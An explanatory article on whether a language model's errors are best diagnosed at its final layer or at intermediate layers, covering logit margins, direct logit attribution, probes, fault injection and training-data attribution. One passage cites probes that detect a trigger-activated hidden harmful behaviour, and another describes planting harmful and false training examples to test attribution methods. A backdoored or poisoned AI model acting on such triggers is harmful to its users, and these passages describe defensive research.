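# Is the final layer the right place to diagnose a language model's errors?

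## How layers produce a word, and what counts as an error

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It computes each piece through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below, and converts only the last layer's output directly into a word. When that word is wrong, researchers with access to the model's internal numbers disagree about which layer to examine. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what it means to ask where an error is, because an error may not show in the place where it began.

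### From tokens to logits

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding. Each layer in turn updates this list, and the list for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 9,600 hidden states, any of which could be examined for an error.

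A layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It compares the current token's hidden state with those of earlier tokens, weights each earlier token by how well the two match, and adds up their information in proportion to the weights. In the prompt "The capital of Australia is", information about "capital" and "Australia" can reach the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next token, only through attention. The second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), passes each position's hidden state separately through a small network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attention mainly moves and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

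Both blocks add their output to the hidden state and leave what was there in place:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(0) is the embedding. The attention block takes h(l) as input, and the MLP block takes h(l) plus the attention output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Applying the formula through all L layers shows that the final state h(L) is the embedding plus everything the layers have added.

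A contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, clearing away what earlier ones had written. This means a correct answer that is present halfway through the layers can be gone by the last one.

Two operations turn the final state into scores:

logits = W_U · norm(h(L))

The first, norm, is the final normalisation, which brings the final state to a standard scale. The classic form subtracts the mean of the state's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction. The second is multiplication by the unembedding, W_U, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is high when the normalised final state points strongly in the direction of that token's vector. The softmax function then converts the logits into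 probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

### The margin and its history

A single logit has little meaning on its own. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note, logits have no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The informative quantity is the margin, the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of its rival. Its formula is short:

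margin = norm(h(L)) · (u₁ − u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the unembedding vectors of the two candidates. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, built their study of model failures on this difference, and they give a sense of its scale: a margin of 1 means that the model considers the first token about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

Since the final state is a sum, the margin is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it using direct logit attribution, which takes the dot product of each component's addition to the residual stream and the first candidate's unembedding vector minus the second's. A positive result means that the component shifted the margin toward the first candidate, and a negative result means that it shifted the margin toward the second.

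In an invented example, two small models, A and B, each have three layers and receive the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The right answer is "Canberra" and the tempting wrong one is "Sydney". The margin is the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney", and it starts at zero.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, amount added | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Model A, margin so far | +1.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
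| Model B, amount added | −2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Model B, margin so far | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Both models end with a margin of −0.5 and answer "Sydney", with odds of about 1.6 to 1 over "Canberra", so the final margin can't be used to tell them apart. In Model A, "Canberra" had a comfortable lead after the second layer, and the last layer reversed it. In Model B, "Sydney" was ahead from the start, and the two later layers removed most of its lead. Blaming the last layer would therefore be right for Model A but wrong for Model B, where that layer moved the margin towards "Canberra".

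The example holds the final normalisation fixed. In a real model, the normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole final state, so each layer's contribution to the margin depends on what all the others have added. For a single completed run, that number is known, and researchers can apply it to every layer's contribution, a simplification that Barez and colleagues also adopt. The simplification is not exact for calculating what the margin would have been without layer 3, because removing a layer also changes that number.

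Another limit of such a table is that it records only what each layer added directly. Layer 3 of Model A computed its −3.0 from a hidden state that layers 1 and 2 had shaped, and something in that state may have caused the reversal. Testing this requires an experiment such as activation patching, in which researchers replace a hidden state with one from another run and check whether the output changes.

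### What counts as an error

An error is a token that is wrong by some outside standard, since nothing in the logits marks it as wrong. A model can assign a false answer a very high probability, and the calculation runs exactly as it does for a true one. The standard is geography for a question about capitals and the exact result for a calculation. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, studied computer programs and used test suites as the standard. One of their examples is a function that should add up the odd values at even positions in a list. The model's version reads naturally, but it steps through the odd positions. Any study of errors is limited by its standard. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that tests are often incomplete, so a program that passes may still be faulty.

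The standard can also be an instruction. In one case from Tan and colleagues, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The model put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The comma is correct English and doesn't make the sentence false, so it is an error only because the user had forbidden commas.

Most answers are many tokens long, so a diagnosis also has to identify which token went wrong. The error token is the first token at which the model's text leaves the correct path. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that concludes in its reasoning that the capital of France is Lyon and then answers "Lyon." The error token is the "Lyon" in the reasoning, which the final answer only repeats.

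Finding the error token takes judgement. In the same study, four language models each proposed a token for every failed answer, and people then checked the proposals. Depending on the benchmark, at least two of the four models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of failures. Counting choices up to three tokens apart raised agreement to between 87% and 89%. The approximate location is therefore usually clear, but the exact token is often uncertain, which is a problem for a method that reads hidden states at a single position.

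Measuring a margin also requires a rival token, and the need for one excludes even more failures. Tan and colleagues accepted a rival only if substituting it for the error token led to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token to lead by more than 1 logit, partly because rounding can shift logits by as much as 0.5. (The two invented models above would have failed this test.) Only 41% of the failures in mathematics met all the conditions, as did only 17% of those in agent tasks, where the model uses software tools over many steps. The researchers found no suitable rival for roughly two thirds of the failures in agent tasks and in tests of instruction-following. The models that produced the failures were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a weak model may go wrong again after its first mistake is corrected. Stronger models might therefore yield more usable cases. Findings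 about the margin at a single token still describe a selected, and probably tidier, group of errors.

In a long answer, the cause of a wrong word may lie in an earlier token as well as in an earlier layer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and attention carries information from it to every later position. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a calculation in which one wrong minus sign changed the answer from 83 to 323, although every later step was correct. Someone who examined the layers only at "323" would find correct arithmetic on an expression that was already wrong. Locating an error therefore means finding both its token position and its layer, and searching through the layers is informative only at the right position. Some failures may not have a single position. Tan and colleagues point to errors that build up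 over several reasoning steps, which their token-by-token method cannot yet handle.

### Detecting, causing and repairing

The usual tool for detecting errors inside a model is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They collect many answers, label each one right or wrong by the outside standard, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results into a score. The researchers then test the probe on answers not used in training. They usually don't know beforehand which layer will work best, so careful researchers, including Ribeiro and colleagues, choose the layer on one set of examples and report results on another.

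A probe's success is often measured by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If the probe is meant to flag wrong answers, an AUC of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one four times out of five. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, even a probe with a high AUC needs a threshold before it can flag answers, and how many right answers it flags by mistake depends on that threshold.

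A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about the error, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step and not used by any later layer. The probe may also have picked up something that merely correlates with errors, such as the length or difficulty of the question. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this the causal gap in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. The gap may not matter for a warning system. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment on models with a hidden harmful behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt, in which a very simple probe recognised the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. That is good enough for an alarm, even though it doesn't show how the trigger works.

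The location of an error can mean three things. It can mean where the error can be detected, which is any hidden state that carries a sign of it. It can mean where the cause lies, which is the hidden state or component that would have to be different for the model to give the right answer. Or it can mean where a repair would work without spoiling other answers.

The answers can differ even in the invented example. In Model B the lean toward the wrong answer comes from layer 1, but an engineer could make the model answer "Canberra" by adding 1.0 to the margin after layer 3. The same adjustment would work in Model A, where the error arose differently. A successful repair at the last layer is therefore poor evidence that the last layer caused the mistake. It may also be a poor repair, because if it applied to every prompt, it would favour "Canberra" just as much when the question was about Australia's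 largest city.

Researchers also can't assume that finding a mechanism will let them control the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that control may be unreliable even after experiments confirm that the mechanism affects the output. One reason is that other parts of the network can compensate when someone alters one of them.

Researchers who favour the final layer argue that errors should be diagnosed there because every influence on the next token has to pass through the final state. Those who favour the intermediate layers reply that the correct answer, or a sign of trouble, can sometimes be read from those layers when it is missing from the output. One way to read it is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an earlier hidden state. A third group follows the error through every layer, arguing that two mistakes with the same final margin can be as different as those of Model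 A and Model B.

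## The case for the final layer

A language model computes its next token from the final state and from nothing else. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a theoretical study of what models learn from predicting text, combine the unembedding and the softmax function in one formula:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · u(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · u(y′))

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, f(x) is the final state after normalisation, and u(y) is the unembedding vector of y. The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Since the unembedding vectors are the same for every prompt, a difference between two prompts can change the next token only by changing f(x). An error in an early or middle layer, such as mixing up two countries or retrieving the wrong date, can therefore change the next token only if it alters the final state.

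When a model picks the more probable of two answers, its choice depends only on the sign of the margin. It gives the first answer when the margin is positive and the second when it is negative. The final state is also the only place where researchers can measure the whole margin. Someone who finds a suspicious pattern in layer 12 still has to show that it lasted long enough to affect the answer, whereas a negative margin in the final state means the model answered wrongly if the first answer is correct.

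### Splitting the margin

Direct logit attribution also shows which components produced the margin. Later papers trace the technique to Elhage and colleagues. In full, it has four steps:

1. Choose the position where the model predicts the token in question, and subtract the unembedding vector of the second candidate from that of the first.
2. Record what each component added to the residual stream at that position.
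3. Take the dot product of each addition and the difference vector from step 1.
4. Divide each result by the number that the final normalisation used in that run.

In an invented case, hidden states consist of only two numbers, the difference vector is (2, −1), and three components write to the stream.

| Component | Amount added | Dot product with (2, −1) | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
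| Embedding | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.2 |
| Attention block | (3, 0) | +6 | +1.2 |
| MLP block | (−2, 6) | −10 | −2.0 |
| Final state (total) | (1, 7) | −5 | −1.0 |

The normalisation in this example divides by the root mean square of the final state, √((1² + 7²)/2) = 5. Real models also multiply each number by a learned gain, but researchers can fold the gain into the unembedding, as the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, explains. The model gives the second answer with a margin of −1.0. According to the table, the MLP block accounts for this result, since the other two contributions add up to +1.0.

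Researchers can split the contributions further. An attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads, small units that each look up information from earlier tokens in their own way. Each head's output is in turn a weighted sum over the earlier tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this to calculate how much each earlier token contributed through each head, and also splits MLP blocks into individual neurons. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up the contributions of whole stretches of the prompt, so researchers can measure how much a particular instruction directly raised or lowered the logit of the next token.

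*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied the method to a common failure, in which a model uses a word the prompt forbids. Attention to the instruction barely differed between failures and successes, so the failures were not simply due to a lack of attention to it. The difference was in the late layers, where the MLP blocks raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. The net push toward the word was therefore 3.1 logits stronger in failures, and the MLP blocks accounted for 2.7 of that.

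The contributions add up to the margin for a completed run, but removing a component would also change the normalisation. Without the MLP block, the final state in the invented case would be (3, 1), with a root mean square of about 2.2, so the margin would be about +2.2 rather than the +1.0 implied by the table. The sign in the table is still correct, because dividing by a positive number can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. The change in normalisation may matter little in real models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports experiments in which suppressing some components made others contribute more, and the changed normalisation explained only a few percent of that increase.

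The larger difficulty is that later components respond to the output of earlier ones. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head can amplify or cancel an earlier head's output. When the later head cancels that output, the earlier head's direct contribution can even have the opposite sign from its real effect. A head's output may also favour the answer only after a later MLP block has transformed it, and direct logit attribution then misses the head's effect.

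*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured such responses in a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Some heads retrieve the right name from earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. Later heads respond to the retrieved name by lowering its logit. Removing the retrieval heads therefore removes a large positive contribution, but it also leaves the later heads with less to suppress. The study defines "repair" as the lost contribution minus the fall in the margin. If the removed heads had contributed 3 logits and the margin fell by only 1, the repair would be 2.

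### Faults with no later layer to correct them

Many later layers can overwrite a mistake made in an early layer, but a mistake in the last layer goes straight into the logits. If the two kinds of mistake were equally common, more of the last-layer ones would lead to wrong answers.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested how much the position of a hardware fault matters. In these faults, a particle or an ageing chip flips a bit in the computer's memory or processor. They used software to flip one bit at a chosen place in a model while it answered a question. To compare layers, they used the same type of fault for every layer and corrupted the calculation of the first answer token, which decides the result in a multiple-choice test.

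Accuracy was about the same for faults anywhere in the early and middle layers and lower for faults in the last three or four, but the difference was small. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 layers, and about 80.3% with a fault in one of the last three. Most of the loss therefore occurred regardless of the fault's position, and a late position added only one or two percentage points. The later layers evidently did not correct all the earlier faults.

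The fault's location within the layer mattered more. Each MLP block expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, then compresses it to its original length. In the last layer, faults in the compression step reduced accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three models tested. Huang and colleagues suggest that compression concentrates the disturbance in fewer numbers. This step is also the last to write to the residual stream before the unembedding, which fits the argument that nothing later can correct its faults.

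However, a flipped bit is a poor stand-in for an ordinary mistake. The flip is random, whereas a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has learned a pattern from its training text, and several layers may reinforce that pattern. The experimenters also chose where each fault would occur, so their results show how much damage a fault does in a given layer, but not how often a model's own mistakes begin there.

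### Errors explained by the last step

Researchers used the last step to explain errors before large language models became common. An image classifier also ends with a matrix that turns a list of features into a score for each class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, called this matrix the decision layer and noted that it was too dense to inspect, because each class could draw on 2,048 features. They kept the features and trained a new decision layer with a penalty for using many of them. About 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the version they studied in detail was right on 72.2% of images, compared with 74.0% for the original.

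For over 30% of the new classifier's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. The researchers then asked people to compare misclassified images with pictures of the features involved, without telling them the right or the predicted class. People judged that the main feature for the wrong class was present in the image in about 70% of cases, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. The earlier layers had thus often detected something that was really there, such as the red tips that led the classifier to mistake another object for maracas, and the error lay in how much weight the decision layer gave it. This is strong evidence for diagnosing such errors at the final layer.

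The researchers also had to construct this case by simplifying the classifier. They explained the simplified classifier's mistakes, most of which had no single responsible feature. In the original classifier, the ten features with the largest weights for each class gave 58% accuracy on their own, and all the others together gave 55%, so a short list of features would have been misleading. A language model's unembedding is dense in the same way.

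In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied a simple programming error in which language models write the wrong number of closing brackets. The seven models they tested have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so completing a line such as "print(str(str(454" requires a single choice, the token with three. All the models, which ranged from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were almost perfect with one or two brackets, but most failed with four.

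The researchers reasoned that every internal computation can affect the output only through components that write to the final logits, so they examined only those components. They multiplied each head's and each neuron's output at the last position by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the right token scored higher than the other three. They considered a component accurate for a bracket count if it passed this test on at least 70% of the prompts.

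| Model | Model's accuracy, three brackets | Model's accuracy, four brackets | Heads accurate on one count only | Heads accurate on two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

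Accuracy on a single count is weak evidence of skill. A head that favours the four-bracket token on every prompt would score 100% on the four-bracket prompts without counting anything. Rai and colleagues therefore use the term "sound mechanism" only when a component is accurate on at least two counts. Components that favour the right token in a narrow range of prompts and wrong ones elsewhere belong to "faulty mechanisms". One head in CodeLlama was close to 100% accurate on all four counts, while the whole model averaged 96%, so the model would have done better if it had relied on that head alone.

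Most components were far less selective. One CodeLlama neuron raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of tokens, depending on the prompt. When four brackets are needed, it raises the four-bracket token's score, but it can't do so without also raising the three-bracket token's. The model outputs the right token only if the sum of many such imprecise contributions favours it. According to the researchers, a bracket error occurs when faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones in that sum, even though some components favour the right token.

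They tested this with a repair called RASTEER. It ranks heads first by how many bracket counts they are accurate on, then by how reliably they promote only the right token. It multiplies the output of the best heads by between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every count, except GPT-2 Small with four brackets. Amplifying 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. On HumanEval, a programming test, CodeLlama fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, Pythia rose slightly, and Llama2 rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. The method also helped with arithmetic, though unevenly. Pythia's accuracy in multiplication rose from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL remained at 0% in addition.

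A further experiment supports the focus on direct contributions. GPT-2 Medium was about 100% accurate with ten heads amplified. Accuracy fell to 4% when the researchers also amplified five heads that matter for the task but write at earlier positions and so can't affect the final logits directly. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each restored accuracy to about 100%. Such redundancy makes repair easier, but it means that a successful repair doesn't identify the one component responsible for the error.

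The results support diagnosing errors from the final *logits*, which is different from diagnosing them in the final *layer*. The four heads in GPT-2 XL that were accurate on at least two counts are in the 14th, 31st, 33rd and 43rd of its 48 layers. CodeLlama's best head is in the second-to-last layer, and its bracket neuron is in the 20th of 32. RASTEER amplifies each head at its own layer and at every position, so later layers receive the amplified output and may contribute to the repair. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were synthetic, which may have exaggerated the gains, and that their additive account may miss components that suppress noise.

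### From wrong answers to training examples

Researchers can also diagnose an error by looking for the training examples that taught it to the model. The usual methods compare gradients, which show how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more probable. If a training example and a wrong answer have similar gradients, the example probably contributed to the answer. Comparing gradients across billions of parameters takes a lot of computation, so researchers have to decide which layers to include.

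*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states instead of parameters, using a method called Representation Gradient Tracing. For each example, the method joins two vectors. The first is the hidden state of the last prompt token, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient for the hidden state of the first response token, which shows how that state would have to change to produce the response. Training examples are suspected of causing a wrong answer if their joined vectors point in nearly the same direction as the wrong answer's.

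The method uses a small set of test prompts to measure how similar the hidden states are before and after each layer. It selects the layer where the similarity is lowest, on the theory that this is where the model shifts most from describing its input to preparing its output. If no single layer has the lowest similarity, the method falls back on the final layer, because it "ultimately governs the model's output".

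The researchers planted bad examples in the training data so that they knew in advance which ones their method should find. In one test, they fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,750 harmless examples and 250 harmful ones. Of the 100 examples that their method ranked highest for a given harmful response, at least 98% were harmful. The best competing method, which compares parameter gradients, scored between 43% and 56%, and random selection would have given 5%. In another test, they taught the models that the chemical symbol for silver was Na by including 100 false examples among 1,000. The models then repeated the error on 80% to 87% of test questions, and between 94% and 98% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were false.

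The choice of layer was not critical. Li and colleagues found that the last layer usually worked well, but when they searched for harmful examples, most other layers did too, and only the early ones were slightly worse. For the false facts, layers with low similarity worked better. The planted examples also resembled one another closely, which is rarely true of the examples that cause a mistake in ordinary training data.

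*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022), an older study, had already argued against using the last layer for this purpose because of a "cancellation effect". By the last layer, a network has reduced very different examples to a few shared features, so training on many of them changes the same parameters. These changes are large but often in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel out during training. Each example then has a high influence score, although the parameters have hardly moved. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, the average similarity between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

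Yeh and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the training examples scored as supporting a prediction and retraining the model. With BERT, an early transformer, trained to recognise toxic comments, deletions based on the last layer lowered the score of the right class by an average of 0.013. Deletions based on the word embeddings, the first layer, lowered it by 0.100. The embeddings' gradients pass backwards through all the later layers and carry information from them, so this result does not mean that the embeddings contain everything needed to judge a comment. In a footnote, the researchers limit their finding about the last layer to models that produce a single classification score, and say that it may not hold for models that generate text.

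Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, replied with experiments on four models, the largest being Mistral 7B. They gave some training examples wrong labels, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained the models. A layer's cancellation had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. They also proved that including parameters with high cancellation can make it easier to tell wrong labels from right ones. Early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results, and the output layer generally gave the worst. In Mistral, the best layers beat the worst by 10% to 15%.

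The output layer's poor ranking depended partly on how the researchers combined scores across test examples. A few very large values can dominate an average. When Vitel and Chhabra instead let each test example vote for the training examples it ranked lowest, the output layer rose from 12th place to first in Mistral for one of the methods, tied with an embedding-based method. The results for the smallest Llama model were less informative because no method beat random removal. Overall, the last layer looks better than Yeh and colleagues suggested, but these results don't single it out as the best layer to use.

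Newer results also vary with the method. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), the best technique for finding training examples with corrupted answers scored about 0.98 in layers 24, 28 and 32, but only 0.56 in layer 35, the deepest one tested. Weaker techniques improved in layer 35, from 0.05 to 0.47.

### Passing through and starting there

Every error passes through the model's final state, but it can start in an earlier layer. In the hypothetical Model B, for example, the mistake came from the first layer.

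The bottleneck also applies to only one token at a time. At each layer, attention at later positions uses the hidden states that earlier positions had on entering that layer, never their final states. An error in layer 10 can therefore influence a word 50 tokens later without passing through the final state of the position where it arose.

Information theory sets another limit. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, a calculation can't add information about anything beyond what was in its input. For a language model this means:

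I(C; h(L)) ≤ I(C; H(l))

C is any property of interest, such as whether the answer is correct, h(L) is the final state, and H(l) is the hidden states of all positions after layer l. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds because the remaining layers compute h(L) using only H(l) and the model's fixed parameters. The final state therefore can't hold more information about errors than H(l), and it may hold less. If two prompts produce different intermediate states but the same final state, no probe on the final state can tell them apart.

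The words "all positions" matter because most probes read only one position. At the last position, the final state can contain more information than an intermediate state, since attention in the layers between them may bring in information from elsewhere in the text.

Information may also be present in a form that a simple probe can't use. The final layer has an advantage here because the model computes next-token scores from its final state with a single matrix multiplication, so the information needed for the next token has to be in a form that this operation can extract. For tokens, this follows from the formula at the start of the section, since the margin f(x) · (u₁ − u₂) equals the logarithm of one token's probability minus that of the other's. Liu and colleagues extend the result to the concepts behind the text, such as its topic or sentiment. They prove that, under certain conditions,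 the final state is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, so a simple probe should be able to recover the concepts.

The theorem's conditions include ideal training and text that almost completely determines the concepts behind it. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem covers concepts that help predict text, and the truth of a statement may not be one of them. If a false claim is common in the training data, a well-trained model will give it a large margin, and a diagnosis that flags only answers with small margins will miss it.

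## The case for the intermediate layers

A model uses its final state at each position only to predict the next token, but attention carries information from its intermediate hidden states to later positions. Training therefore rewards a model for keeping a fact in its intermediate layers if any later token depends on it, but for keeping it in the final state only if the next token does. Researchers who favour the intermediate layers argue that the last layers discard or obscure much of what the model computed earlier.

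Suppose a model has just named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The final layer's state at "Sydney" is used to predict the next token, which is probably a full stop whether or not the answer is right, so it doesn't need to contain any sign of the mistake. An intermediate layer's state at the same position may still combine information about Sydney and Australia in a way that lets a probe detect the mistake.

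The late layers can lose information by cancelling it, or by adding so much else that a simple probe can no longer separate it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found signs of the second effect in models that count objects in images. Probes for the true count stopped improving in earlier layers, while probes for the model's own answer did best near the end in three of the four models. A probe with a separate score for each possible count could still find the true count in the later layers, but a probe that placed all counts on a single scale became less reliable there.

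### Better descriptions of a text

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers as sources of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a whole text for purposes such as search. They tested Pythia and Llama 3, which write from left to right; BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides; Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention; and LLM2Vec models, which are language models adapted to produce embeddings. They used each layer's embeddings to classify texts, group similar texts and rank texts by relevance in 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection.

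On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the final layer. The best layer was often near the middle of the model, and its average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%.

To explain the result, the researchers measured three properties of each layer. Entropy describes how widely the hidden states of a prompt's tokens spread across different directions. In its usual form, the formula is:

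S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along direction i. The entropy is 0 if all the states lie along one direction, and log 10, or about 2.3, if they spread evenly over ten. Low entropy means the layer has compressed its input into a few directions.

Curvature is the average angle by which the path through the hidden states of successive tokens turns. To measure invariance, the researchers made small changes to prompts, such as swapping characters at random, and checked whether the hidden states of an altered prompt stayed closer to those of the original than to those of other prompts.

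Entropy dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, varied less across Mamba's layers, and stayed high throughout BERT. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, all the measures were strongly related to a layer's performance on the embedding tasks. Skean and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers remove irrelevant detail but keep the meaning, whereas the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training task.

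Experiments with image models support this explanation. AIM, an image transformer trained to predict an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text, did best in its intermediate layers. Four image transformers with other training goals became steadily more accurate towards the last layer. But the five models also differ in other ways. BERT also did best before its last layer, although it wasn't trained to predict text from left to right, so that kind of training can't be the whole explanation.

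The 32 tasks concern the topic, category or similarity of existing texts, and none involves a wrong answer from the model. A layer that produces better text embeddings therefore isn't necessarily a better place to diagnose errors. A final layer that is poor at grouping articles by topic could still be the best place to detect a wrong date.

### Signs of an error in the hidden states

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for signs of the errors themselves. They studied four small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. The models answered freely, and the researchers labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. They then trained linear probes on hidden states from different layers and tokens.

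Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of the prompt or of the response. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, which determine whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". For each token position, they chose the layer to probe using separate validation data. The table gives the probes' AUCs for two of the models.

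| Model and dataset | Last token of the response | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, trivia | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, gender bias in pronouns | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, mathematics | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, trivia | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, gender bias in pronouns | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, mathematics | 0.82 | 0.95 |

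These gains come from reading a different token, not a different layer. The evidence about layers is in the researchers' maps of AUC by layer and token, where the middle to later layers often gave the best results. The signal was strong at the end of the prompt, weakened as the response went on, and peaked at the exact answer tokens.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually achieved an AUC above 0.5 but rarely beat a simple score based on the output logits of the answer tokens. Their measure of transfer was generous because it counted a reversed signal as a success, treating an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

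More recent work on tool use also found limited transfer. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trained probes to detect wrong values in a model's instructions to software tools, then tested them on a different dataset. Their AUC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75 in layers 50% to 60% of the way through the models, about 0.10 higher than in the first layers. This fits Skean and colleagues' finding that the middle layers hold the most general features.

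Orgad and colleagues also asked each model the same question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Their probes could recognise questions that produced many different answers, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.90. They were much worse at recognising questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67. Diagnosing errors by small margins tends to miss these repeated errors too.

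In a further test, using the probe to choose one of the 30 answers to each question raised accuracy on all three datasets tested. With Mistral-7b-instruct, the gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question on which the model had shown no preference for the right answer. Hidden states can therefore contain information that helps identify the right answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one.

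### Right answers that a model doesn't write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They take a factual question with a set of plausible answers, some correct and some incorrect, and a method that scores each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the method ranks the pair correctly if it scores the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal calculations gets a clearly higher average K than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

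One question in the study asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The researchers used Gemma 2 to score two correct and four incorrect answers, which gave eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring answers by the probability that the model would write them put "BMW" first and ranked three pairs correctly. Scoring them by the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether each answer was true ranked five correctly. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

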